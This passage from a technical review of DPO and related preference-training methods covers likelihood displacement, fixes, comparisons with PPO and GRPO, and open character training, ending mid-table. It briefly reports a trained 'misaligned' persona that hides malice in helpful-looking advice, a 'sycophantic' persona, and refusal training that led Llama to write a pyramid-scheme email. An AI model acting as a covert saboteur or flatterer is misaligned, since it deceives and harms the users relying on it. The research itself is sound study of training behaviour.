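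This calculation keeps the unembeddings fixed, but real training also changes them, which helps the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that when only the unembeddings change and the hidden embedding stays fixed, the probability of a single-token chosen answer never falls. This counts against an earlier explanation, the "squeezing effect", in which pushing down the rejected token mostly raises the probability of tokens that are already likely. The effect does occur, but in that setting the upward push on the chosen token outweighs it.

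Real models behave much like the toy model. Razin and colleagues used prompts that each contain a statement, and the model replies with one token to agree or disagree. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred token and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, so it would not show a later recovery.

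| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes"; a variant of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah"; variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
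| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never"; variants of "sure" |

The variants differ only in capitalization or a leading space, so they are harmless. The opposite meanings appeared only where the chosen and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to large datasets, models too small to fit them, or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary for displacement, since here it occurred with one prompt and an 8-billion-parameter model, and also without SFT.

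### The CHES score

In an answer of many tokens, the model computes a new hidden embedding at every token, and these embeddings also affect displacement. Razin and colleagues summarise their effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle S_c,\,S_r\rangle-\lVert S_c\rVert^2$$

$S_c$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over the chosen answer, and $S_r$ is the same sum over the rejected answer. The angle brackets denote an inner product, and $\lVert S_c\rVert^2$ is the inner product of $S_c$ with itself.

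Roughly, an update on a pair raises the probability of answers with embeddings like the chosen one's and lowers the probability of answers with embeddings like the rejected one's. The chosen answer can itself resemble the rejected one, so the update can affect it in both directions. The first term measures how strongly lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen one's, and the second measures how strongly the chosen answer's own update raises it. If $S_c$ is (3, 1) and $S_r$ is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3, which predicts displacement. If $S_r$ is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found direct evidence that updates affect similar answers, as one gradient step on a pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning but barely changed that of an unrelated answer.

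The CHES score is an approximation. The proof behind it assumes that training can move every hidden embedding freely, and it describes only the momentary direction of change. Razin and colleagues also replaced a set of coefficients with ones because they had measured them to be mostly positive. To test whether the score still predicts displacement, they ranked the pairs in two public datasets by CHES for each of three models, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-judged comparisons, the order of the subsets by score exactly matched their order by severity of displacement. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs made their chosen answers more likely. Others had proposed edit distance, which counts the characters that differ between the two answers, as a warning sign, but it was not a useful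 predictor.

A longer rejected answer also usually has a higher score in Llama-3-8B, because more than 99% of the inner products between the embeddings of two answers are positive. To remove this effect, Razin and colleagues divided each sum by the number of tokens when they used CHES to filter data. Computing the scores takes one pass of the model over the dataset, with no training.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

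Razin and colleagues wanted to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse harmful requests more often. For each request, they sampled two on-policy answers from the model itself and had a judge model label each one as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to choose between answers with the same label. Because the models already refused most requests, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

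DPO reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. For one prompt, a request for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme, the chosen and rejected answers were both polite refusals in nearly the same words. After training, Llama wrote the email. The developers were training the models only to refuse, so this loss of safety differs from the one that often occurs as a side effect of making a model more helpful.

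Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and refusal rates no longer fell. Keeping up to 15% worked as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. The high-scoring pairs mostly contained two refusals or two non-refusals. A developer with 2,540 pairs would have only 127 left after the 5% filter.

Filtering mainly changed where the lost probability went and did not stop displacement. The chosen answers still lost about 28 points of log-probability on average in Llama and 46 in Gemma, compared with 48 and 59 without the filter. Since the models kept refusing, the lost probability presumably went to other refusals.

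### Persona rewrites and mathematics

Developers often make persona data by rewriting an answer in another tone while keeping its content. The hidden embeddings of the two answers about dense bread are probably close, and the rejected answer's extra length raises the unnormalised score further. In the toy example, "Yes" gained probability because it lies further in the direction that leads from "Never" to "No". For the bread pair, that direction leads from gushing to plain, and curt answers may lie further along it and gain probability too. This is a guess from the geometry, but a developer can check it by reading a few dozen samples.

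In mathematics, a correct and an incorrect chain of thought often match until a single mistake, like the two versions of 48 + 37 + 26. Displacement is also less likely to be harmless, because a sum has only one right result, whereas a question about bread has dozens of acceptable replies. Probability that leaves the correct derivation can easily move to a wrong step such as "carry 1". Razin and colleagues interpret earlier reports that DPO lowered mathematics scores as cases of displacement.

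Not every set of reasoning pairs has this effect. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 67,822 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions written by models of 4 to 14 billion parameters from the same family. The chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The paper's explanation is that the pairs were close to what the model would write itself. That can't be the full explanation, because the refusal pairs were on-policy too. The two solutions in each pair differed in correctness, whereas the two answers in most of the refusal pairs hardly differed in any way that mattered.

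### When the fall is harmless

Displacement does no harm if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. This is probably common for open-ended requests, which would explain why DPO often improves chat models even when the chosen answers lose probability. A fall of a few points is also tiny per token in a long answer.

Sometimes the chosen answer should become less likely. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) consider a model whose answers usually score 9 out of 10. It is trained on pairs in which the chosen answer scores 8 and the rejected one scores 6. The comparison is correct, but imitating the chosen answer would make the model worse. They estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback. A developer who trains a recent small model on an old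 public dataset is likely to have this problem.

### Adding a likelihood term

The simplest repair adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

In the worked example, the outcome with log-probabilities of −42 and −52 now has a loss of 0.201 + 42λ, and the outcome with −38 and −45 has a loss of 0.263 + 38λ. The second loss is lower when λ exceeds about 0.016. Liu and colleagues describe two methods from the same period as DPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF, that already contained such a term. Developers also use this kind of term in character training, which the section on persona covers.

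In the refusal experiment, the term raised the chosen answers' log-probabilities by 20 points in Gemma and 29 in Llama and prevented the fall in refusals. Filtering by CHES still produced more refusals than the term did, so raising the chosen answers' log-probabilities does not fully solve the problem.

The gain is small on general chat. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on UltraFeedback and tried five weights from 0.01 to 0.5. The best weight, 0.03, raised the length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 24.3% to 26.1% and left the uncorrected rate at 21.9%. The share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer was more probable than the rejected one rose from 55.9% to 56.3%. A different change, which treats the reference model as neutral wherever it favours the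 rejected answer, raised the corrected win rate to 28.8%, the uncorrected rate to 28.5% and the share of pairs to 60.4%. The falling probability of the chosen answer may therefore not have been the main problem for chat.

The weight does not carry over between implementations, because some may sum the term over tokens and others average it. Yuan and colleagues mention that with a weight of 0.5, the term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, which is plausible only if they averaged it. Averaging over 40 tokens would raise the break-even weight in the worked example from 0.016 to 0.62.

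### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a penalty only when the chosen answer is less probable than under the reference model. With $m$ as the margin and $\rho_\theta$ as the probability ratio from the DPO loss, the loss on one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(m-\beta\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\log\rho_\theta(y_c)\big)\Big)$$

In the example, the chosen answer has fallen by 2 points. With λ at 5, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1, which cuts the margin from 1.5 to 0.5 and raises the loss from 0.201 to 0.474. The outcome in which the chosen answer gained still has a loss of 0.263, which is now clearly the lower of the two. While the penalty is active, it multiplies the upward push on the chosen answer, relative to the downward push on the rejected one, by 1 + λ. The penalty disappears once the chosen answer is back at its reference probability, whereas the plain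 likelihood term would keep pushing that probability up.

*BPO* (2025) compares several losses on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, using five sets of competition problems.

| Training | Average of five benchmarks | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 35.0% | 66.4% | 23.3% |
| SFT | 44.4% | 73.2% | 20.0% |
| DPO | 41.0% | 71.2% | 6.7% |
| DPO-Positive | 44.9% | 77.0% | 23.3% |

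DPO-Positive avoided the damage, which fits the view that displacement is harmful in mathematics. It beat plain SFT by only half a point on average, so the penalty made preference training safe here but not very useful. The large gap in the AIME column, between 6.7% and 23.3%, is a difference of only five problems out of 30.

### Anchored Preference Optimization

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that the developer should decide which way the chosen answer moves. Their Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) has two main versions. With $r_c$ and $r_r$ as the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, the losses are

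$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(r_c)+\sigma(r_r),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(r_c)-\sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits pairs whose chosen answers are better than what the model writes. When the chosen answers are worse than the model's own, APO-down is the better fit, because it lowers the likelihood of both answers and lowers the rejected one's more.

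APO-zero weights the push on the chosen answer separately from the push on the rejected one, whereas DPO gives both the same weight. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by 50 while the chosen answer's has not changed. In DPO, the shared weight is now 0.007, so training will do little more to raise the chosen answer's probability. In APO-zero, the weight on the rejected answer has also fallen to 0.007, but the weight on the chosen answer is still at its maximum of 0.25.

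D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 prompts, with preference pairs from several sources. The table shows how many points the best of 18 checkpoints gained on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Each cell lists the gain on the June 2024 version first and the gain on the August version second.

| Source of the pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
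|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from other models, ranked by a judge | 1.10 / 4.30 | 0.80 / 4.65 | 2.70 / 4.80 |
| The model's own answers, ranked by a judge | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 3.65 / 4.25 |
| The model's own answer and a light revision by GPT-4 Turbo | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 |

As predicted, the best version of APO depended on the pairs. Lightly revised answers, in the last row, gave the best result of all when trained with a loss that keeps the chosen answer likely, which complicates the advice to avoid similar pairs. A light revision isolates what made the answer better, so a developer who rewrites answers for persona data may do better to keep the pairs and change the loss. The evidence for this is thin, however. On the revised pairs, APO-zero led DPO by 7 points on the June questions but by less than 1 on the August questions. Choosing the best of 18 checkpoints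 on the test itself also inflates every number in the table. Hugging Face later chose APO for its 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, which the section on released models describes.

### Filtering pairs and what it discards

In practice, most filters use quality scores instead of CHES. *COIG-P* (2025), a Chinese preference dataset, dropped every pair whose answers an LLM judge had scored similarly. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model generally improved as the minimum score gap rose to 2.0 and got worse beyond that, presumably because too few pairs or too little variety remained. *DharmaOCR* (2026) built 237,260 candidate pairs to train small models that read text from images, then filtered them in several stages, partly to avoid this kind of probability shift. It deliberately kept examples of degenerate text as rejected answers. Neither project isolated its filter's effect on displacement, so the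 refusal experiment remains the clearest test.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that filtering out similar pairs discards whatever a model could learn from them. Their method, ComPO, uses ordinary preference training on the clear pairs. For a pair to which the reference model gives similar likelihoods, it makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change both raises the likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and combines the results into an update. The DPO loss, by contrast, requires only that the gap between the two widen. Chen and colleagues report better win rates than existing direct methods on models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen3 families, along with signs of less displacement on individual pairs. However, ComPO must evaluate the pair again for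 every random change, so it loses some of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

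## Experiments comparing DPO with RLHF and other training methods

DPO did at least as well as PPO on every task in the first comparisons, in 2023. However, some of the PPO runs were weak, and within a year researchers with better-tuned runs had mostly found that PPO did better. For small models, the ranking still depends on model size, the task and the source of the answers.

### The original tests

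Rafailov and colleagues began with a task whose true reward they could measure. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on film reviews, then trained it to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward and labelled the preference pairs. Across 22 training runs, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

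The derivation of DPO implies that no method can beat a PPO run that uses the true reward and reaches its optimum, so these PPO runs must not have reached it. The test is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimise, but better tuning of PPO could close such a gap.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person and rated DPO's summary better 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most probable token. At high temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to that of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's declined much less.

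People who compared summaries from the DPO and PPO models preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the standard error is about 3 points, so the preference is probably real but may be slight. On the same comparisons, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they did not, so a four-point lead in GPT-4's judgments looks fragile. The gap was wider on news articles, which neither model had trained on: DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons, while PPO's did so in 26%.

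The third task, dialogue with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, hardly tested PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tried a PPO-trained model that others had published but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia. As a stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this compute-intensive procedure, which is a good result, but it doesn't show how well a competent PPO run would have done.

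### Better-tuned PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, identified three changes that improve PPO: normalising its estimates of how much each token helped, using much larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy. On a 34-billion-parameter code model, basic PPO cut the share of introductory programming problems solved within five attempts from 38.6% to 18.0%, while PPO with all three changes raised it to 44.4%.

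They then ran the tuned version on dialogue with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. Iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples new answers from the current model and has a reward model rank them, narrowed the gap to 36% for PPO and 28% for iterative DPO.

In experiments by Xu and colleagues with the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, SFT solved 30.0% of the introductory problems, PPO 29.4% and iterative DPO 20.9%. PPO overtook SFT only at 13 and 34 billion parameters, so the results do not support their statement that PPO surpassed the other methods in all cases. The labels came from running the programs, so noisy preferences can't explain why iterative DPO did badly.

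*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using the same labelled data and 11 benchmarks. Across five datasets, PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher than DPO on a 13-billion-parameter model. It was ahead by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method. In a wider test of preference datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

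They repeated the comparison on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Average of all benchmarks | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 61.3 | 58.6 |
| DPO | 64.1 | 56.2 |
| PPO, 8-billion reward model | 64.9 | 57.0 |
| PPO, 70-billion reward model | 65.8 | 60.8 |
| The same, with extra mathematics and code prompts | 58.9 | 40.6 |

DPO gained 2.8 points, while PPO with a reward model of the same size gained 3.6, although one sentence in the paper says DPO did better at this size. Reasoning rose above the SFT level only with the much larger reward model, which a developer with one graphics card cannot run. The PPO run in the last row went wrong after a change only to the prompts, which shows how easily this can happen.

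### Why fresh answers help

The usual explanation for PPO's lead is that a fixed dataset has no feedback on the answers the model gives as training changes it. Training on the bread pairs might make the assistant curt, for example, and more training on them wouldn't fix this because none of them contains a curt answer. A method that samples from the model during training would produce some curt answers, and a judge could score them lower.

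Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO in a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers to each. DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that answer was not covered by the preference pairs. PPO's reward model also gave too high a reward to some answers outside the pairs, but the KL penalty on PPO's own samples kept their probability low.

Their safety experiment shows how much DPO's results depend on the model it starts from. DPO on a public safety dataset made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answer safely 55.4% of the time. First fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers raised this to 71.8%, and two rounds of iterative DPO brought it to 99.7%. Ordinary DPO, without fresh sampling, reached 95.8% once the researchers removed the pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe, much as removing similar pairs fixed the refusal training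 of Razin and colleagues. PPO reached 99.5% and gave much more helpful answers than either iterative DPO or DPO on the filtered pairs.

PPO and DPO differ in many ways besides sampling, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of sampling. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept the loss the same and changed only where the answers came from. They used IPO, a variant of the DPO loss with a finite target for the margin, mostly on models with 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced the human judge. On all four datasets, training on fresh samples gave higher win rates at the same KL divergence and a higher peak win rate.

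They then tested several explanations:

- **Coverage.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the order, and trained a new model on the result. On three of the four datasets this was little better than the original fixed data, even though the model saw every answer that the online run had seen. Light shuffling did no harm.
- **Quality.** They trained on pairs written by the finished online model, whose answers were much better. The new model barely improved on SFT.
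- **Ranking.** Models trained on fixed data ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, against less than 50% for the online models, yet they wrote worse answers.
- **Size.** The gap narrowed only slowly as they scaled the policy up to 3 and 11 billion parameters.

Taking at least one answer in each pair from the SFT model did help, because training then began close to what the model would write. This is easy to do. The first two results also suggest that a model learns most from an answer when it is already likely to give that answer. A fixed dataset can't ensure this throughout training, even if it is larger or better.

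*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, a 2026 study of protein structure models, also found that online DPO can outperform offline DPO, but the advantage depended on the number of scored samples. With 100 samples, the two methods performed about the same. With 1,000, online DPO reached a structural similarity score of 0.708 on a scale from 0 to 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57.

### Small models and GRPO

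Recent comparisons mostly replace PPO with GRPO, which needs no value model. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The DPO pairs came from the models' own answers. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
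| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

GRPO scored highest at 1.5 billion parameters, where it took about six times as long as SFT. At 0.5 billion, it took 46 times as long as the best offline methods and did slightly worse. Li attributes the difference to the larger model solving enough problems by itself to learn from its successes. Two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion, so a poor choice of online loss could lower the score by far more than online training raised it.

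The scores in the table largely reflect how the models format their answers. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 10.7% to 62.9% when the scoring program accepted the number in any format. On MATH, a harder test, the five trained 1.5-billion-parameter models differed by only 0.54 points, and GRPO came fourth. The big differences on GSM8K therefore don't show that any method taught much more mathematics than another.

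Li also tested 19 alternatives to the DPO loss at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each, and found none significantly better than DPO's 49.8%. SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO, but the test was too weak to establish that. Scores varied by about two points between seeds, and the significance threshold had to be strict enough for 19 comparisons, so a gain needed to be five or six points to be significant. The two best alternatives, ORPO at 53.9% and DPO-Positive at 53.6%, both include a term that keeps the chosen answer likely, which fits the evidence on displacement in mathematics.

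Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, found a different order on the same family of models. DPO scored higher than GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters (31.5% to 25.0%) and 3 billion (16.5% to 5.5%), but GRPO scored higher at 7 billion (72.0% to 43.5%). The test had only 200 questions, so the gap at 1.5 billion could easily be chance. Both methods did worse at 3 billion than at 1.5 billion, which Mohammadi and colleagues attribute to using the same settings at every size. The 7-billion result may mean only that GRPO lowered the model's score less than DPO did, since the untrained model scored 75.8% in Li's tests, though with a different prompt.

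GRPO can also be hard to get working. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to adapt Llama models to statistics, tried GRPO first but switched to DPO after running into several problems. DPO slightly improved the best SFT version on all three tests, but lowered another version's GSM8K score. When GRPO works, it may not need a long run. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), most of the gains on GSM8K came within about 500 steps, and models with 4 and 7 billion parameters benefited little from larger groups of answers.

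### Online DPO

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss and replaces the fixed dataset with answers from the current model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the loop:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Make the highest-scoring answer the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.
4. Take a DPO step on these pairs, then return to step 1 with the updated policy.

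*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes a simpler version of online DPO, which samples two answers and has an LLM judge pick the better one. For arithmetic problems, a program could score the answers instead. Either way, the update treats the sampled answers as ordinary data, so the gradient is the same as in the derivation and the method needs no value model. GRPO would learn from all the scores in a group, whereas online DPO uses only the best and worst answers.

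The first two steps take the most compute. For 2,540 prompts with 16 answers of 300 tokens each, the model must generate about 12 million tokens per pass, and the scorer must process them all. The reference model must also compute log-probabilities for every new answer, so a program can no longer compute them once at the start and then unload that model.

Working in rounds saves some of this. *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes training Yi-Lightning, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, with DPO on fixed data, followed by two online rounds with 16 answers per prompt. Before each round, the developers stored the reference model's log-probabilities for all the pairs. Answers go slightly out of date within a round, but the shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests this does little harm. Mistral also used online DPO to train its small Ministral 3 models.

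Other methods generate fewer answers. *OPTune* (2024) generates new answers only for the prompts whose current answers score lowest. It also gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in score, whereas the plain DPO loss ignores the size of the difference. But the model learns little from even a pair with a large difference if it already ranks the pair correctly, because the weight in the DPO gradient is then close to zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, therefore estimate how large a gradient each pair would produce. Calculating this exactly would require both the policy and the reference model, but they show that the ratio of the answers' probabilities under the policy alone is a good enough guide as long as the two models stay close.

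Their system, DOTA, uses this measure to choose questions before the model writes any answers. Earlier selection methods had the model answer every question first, which used up most of the computation they saved. DOTA cut total computation to about a third on models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with no loss of quality across 13 tasks. However, selection does not always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat*, a 2026 study of online DPO, compared active selection with random choice and found random choice hard to beat. A developer should at least try training on a random third of the prompts before building a more complex selection method.

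### On-policy distillation

A developer with access to a strong model may not need preference data. In ordinary distillation, a small student model learns to reproduce text written by a larger teacher. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, points out that the student then learns only in situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, its training does not cover what comes next. Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own text, but an incorrect final answer does not show which step was wrong.

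On-policy distillation combines the two. The student writes an answer $y$, and the teacher grades every token by how probable it would have found it. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_t\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

This is the KL penalty from RLHF, with the teacher in place of the reference model and no reward. Suppose the student is adding 48 + 37 + 26 and gives a full stop after "Write 1" a probability of 0.6. The teacher would continue with "and carry 2", so it gives the full stop a probability of only 0.01. The difference in log-probability is 4.1 at the full stop and close to zero at the earlier tokens, where both models agree, so the correction applies mainly to the mistake. A DPO pair can target the mistake in this way only if its two answers are identical up to that point.

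Lu reports that this detailed feedback makes training much more efficient than reinforcement learning. He also used the method to restore behaviour that an assistant had lost while learning new facts. His comparisons don't include DPO, so they don't show whether DPO or this method is better for a small model. Unlike DPO, this method requires the teacher's token probabilities, which a service that returns only text does not provide, and the two models should share a vocabulary. It trains the student only to match the teacher, so for a persona, the teacher must already have the right manner, or at least be able to keep it up when prompted.

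### SFT, DPO and LoRA on GPT-2

At the smallest scale, Feng and Yang used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to test whether DPO adds anything to SFT in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*. The model had to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. In each preference pair, the correct label was the chosen answer and the wrong label was the rejected one.

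| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT alone | 89.87% |
| DPO alone | 89.46% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Each figure comes from one run, and the 0.18-point gain from adding DPO to SFT is no larger than the sampling error on 40,430 test items. DPO helped equally little when the same model continued Shakespeare's sonnets. Training on 97 preference pairs raised a score for overlap with the original sonnets by 0.19, while training on 325 pairs from only 65 prompts produced no gain.

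The DPO loss that Feng and Yang state leaves out the reference model. If their code follows this formula, their first experiment compares two very similar methods, and we would expect DPO alone to match SFT, as it did. Let $z$ be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. With only two labels, the SFT loss is exactly $-\log\sigma(z)$, and their DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$. The two would be identical at a beta of 1, and at their value of 0.2 the DPO loss is a softer version of the SFT loss.

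Standard DPO would use $\beta(z-z_{\text{ref}})$, which gives every pair a weight of 0.5 at the start of training after SFT. Without the reference model, a pair that the SFT model gets right with $z=5$ starts with a weight of 0.27, and one that it gets wrong with $z=-5$ starts with 0.73. The stated loss therefore gives more weight to mistakes from the first step. The results are weak evidence about standard DPO after SFT, and the sonnet test has the same problem.

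The missing term does not affect the comparison between SFT with full fine-tuning and SFT with LoRA. Full fine-tuning scored 89.87% and LoRA scored 87.70%. LoRA saved no time because computation, not memory, limited the training speed. Li found almost no difference between the two methods on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, so LoRA's lower score here may be specific to very small models or to this task.

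### Where each method has won

Few of these experiments gave the methods equal computing time. A developer who skips GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters could use the sixfold saving in computing time to produce more or better preference pairs. Ivison and colleagues' results on data quality suggest that this might improve the model more than changing the method would.

| Method | Conditions under which it came out ahead |
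|---|---|
| SFT | Correct solutions to copy and a model too weak to find many itself: programming at 7 billion parameters (Xu and colleagues); best offline method on GSM8K at 1.5 billion (Li) |
| DPO on fixed pairs | PPO with little tuning (Rafailov and colleagues); better than SFT on GSM8K at 7 billion, with pairs from the model's own answers (Li) |
| PPO | Careful tuning and a good reward model, in dialogue at 7 billion (Xu and colleagues) and on general benchmarks at 8 billion (Ivison and colleagues) |
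| GRPO | Answers a program can check and a model that already solves a fair share: GSM8K at 1.5 billion (Li) |
| Online or iterative DPO | Better than fixed pairs in dialogue with a usable reward model, but still behind tuned PPO (Xu and colleagues) |
| On-policy distillation | Better than reinforcement learning when a strong teacher exposes its token probabilities (Lu); untested against DPO |

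## Experiments on persona

Experiments on persona rely on classifiers, LLM judges and a few human readers. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI shape the manner and apparent values of their assistants in a stage called character training, but have not published the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They trained 11 personas into each of three small instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

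Eight of the personas mostly concern style: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three concern values. "Flourishing" is candid and puts the good of humanity first, "loving" is gentle and cares for all living beings, and "misaligned" is a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-looking advice.

### From a written constitution to preference pairs

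Each persona begins as a constitution, a hand-written list of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The pairs then need no human labels:

1. Collect prompts. Maiya and colleagues combined a public dataset, LIMA, with new prompts for each statement in the constitution. They wrote several by hand and had a large model produce more in the same vein.
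2. Give the constitution to a larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, and tell it to embody the persona. Its answers are the chosen ones.
3. Give the same prompts to the small student model with no such instructions. Its answers are the rejected ones.
4. Train the student on the pairs with DPO.

A developer who wants the plain-spoken baking assistant would write a statement such as "I stay calm and do not gush" once, and the teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, would write all the chosen answers. But the two answers in each pair also differ in length, vocabulary, knowledge and every other way that GLM differs from the student, so the pairs teach the student to write like GLM as well as to adopt the persona. Having the student write the chosen answers in persona would isolate the persona better, provided the small model can do so convincingly.

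The DPO stage used LoRA with a rank of 64, a batch size of 32, a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5e-5 (the paper prints $5^{-5}$, presumably a typo). Maiya and colleagues added a per-token KL penalty and a likelihood term, weighted at 0.1, that counteracts any fall in the probability of the chosen answers.

The second stage is SFT. The DPO-trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. It is then trained on all of this text for one epoch to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. In one reflection, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The public weights merge the results of both stages, so they do not reflect the effect of DPO alone.

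The finished models differ more in manner than in substance. When a user asked where to buy steroids, all three models refused. The original Llama declined in one short sentence, the sarcastic version joked about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and pointed to legal supplements, and the loving version gently suggested healthier approaches.

### Staying in character

Maiya and colleagues tested whether a trained model keeps to its persona when the conversation starts without it. The original model answered a prompt in its usual style, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". A classifier predicted which of the 11 personas had written the second answer. The table gives its F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most of a persona's answers and seldom attributes other personas' answers to it. Random guessing would score about 0.09.

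| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
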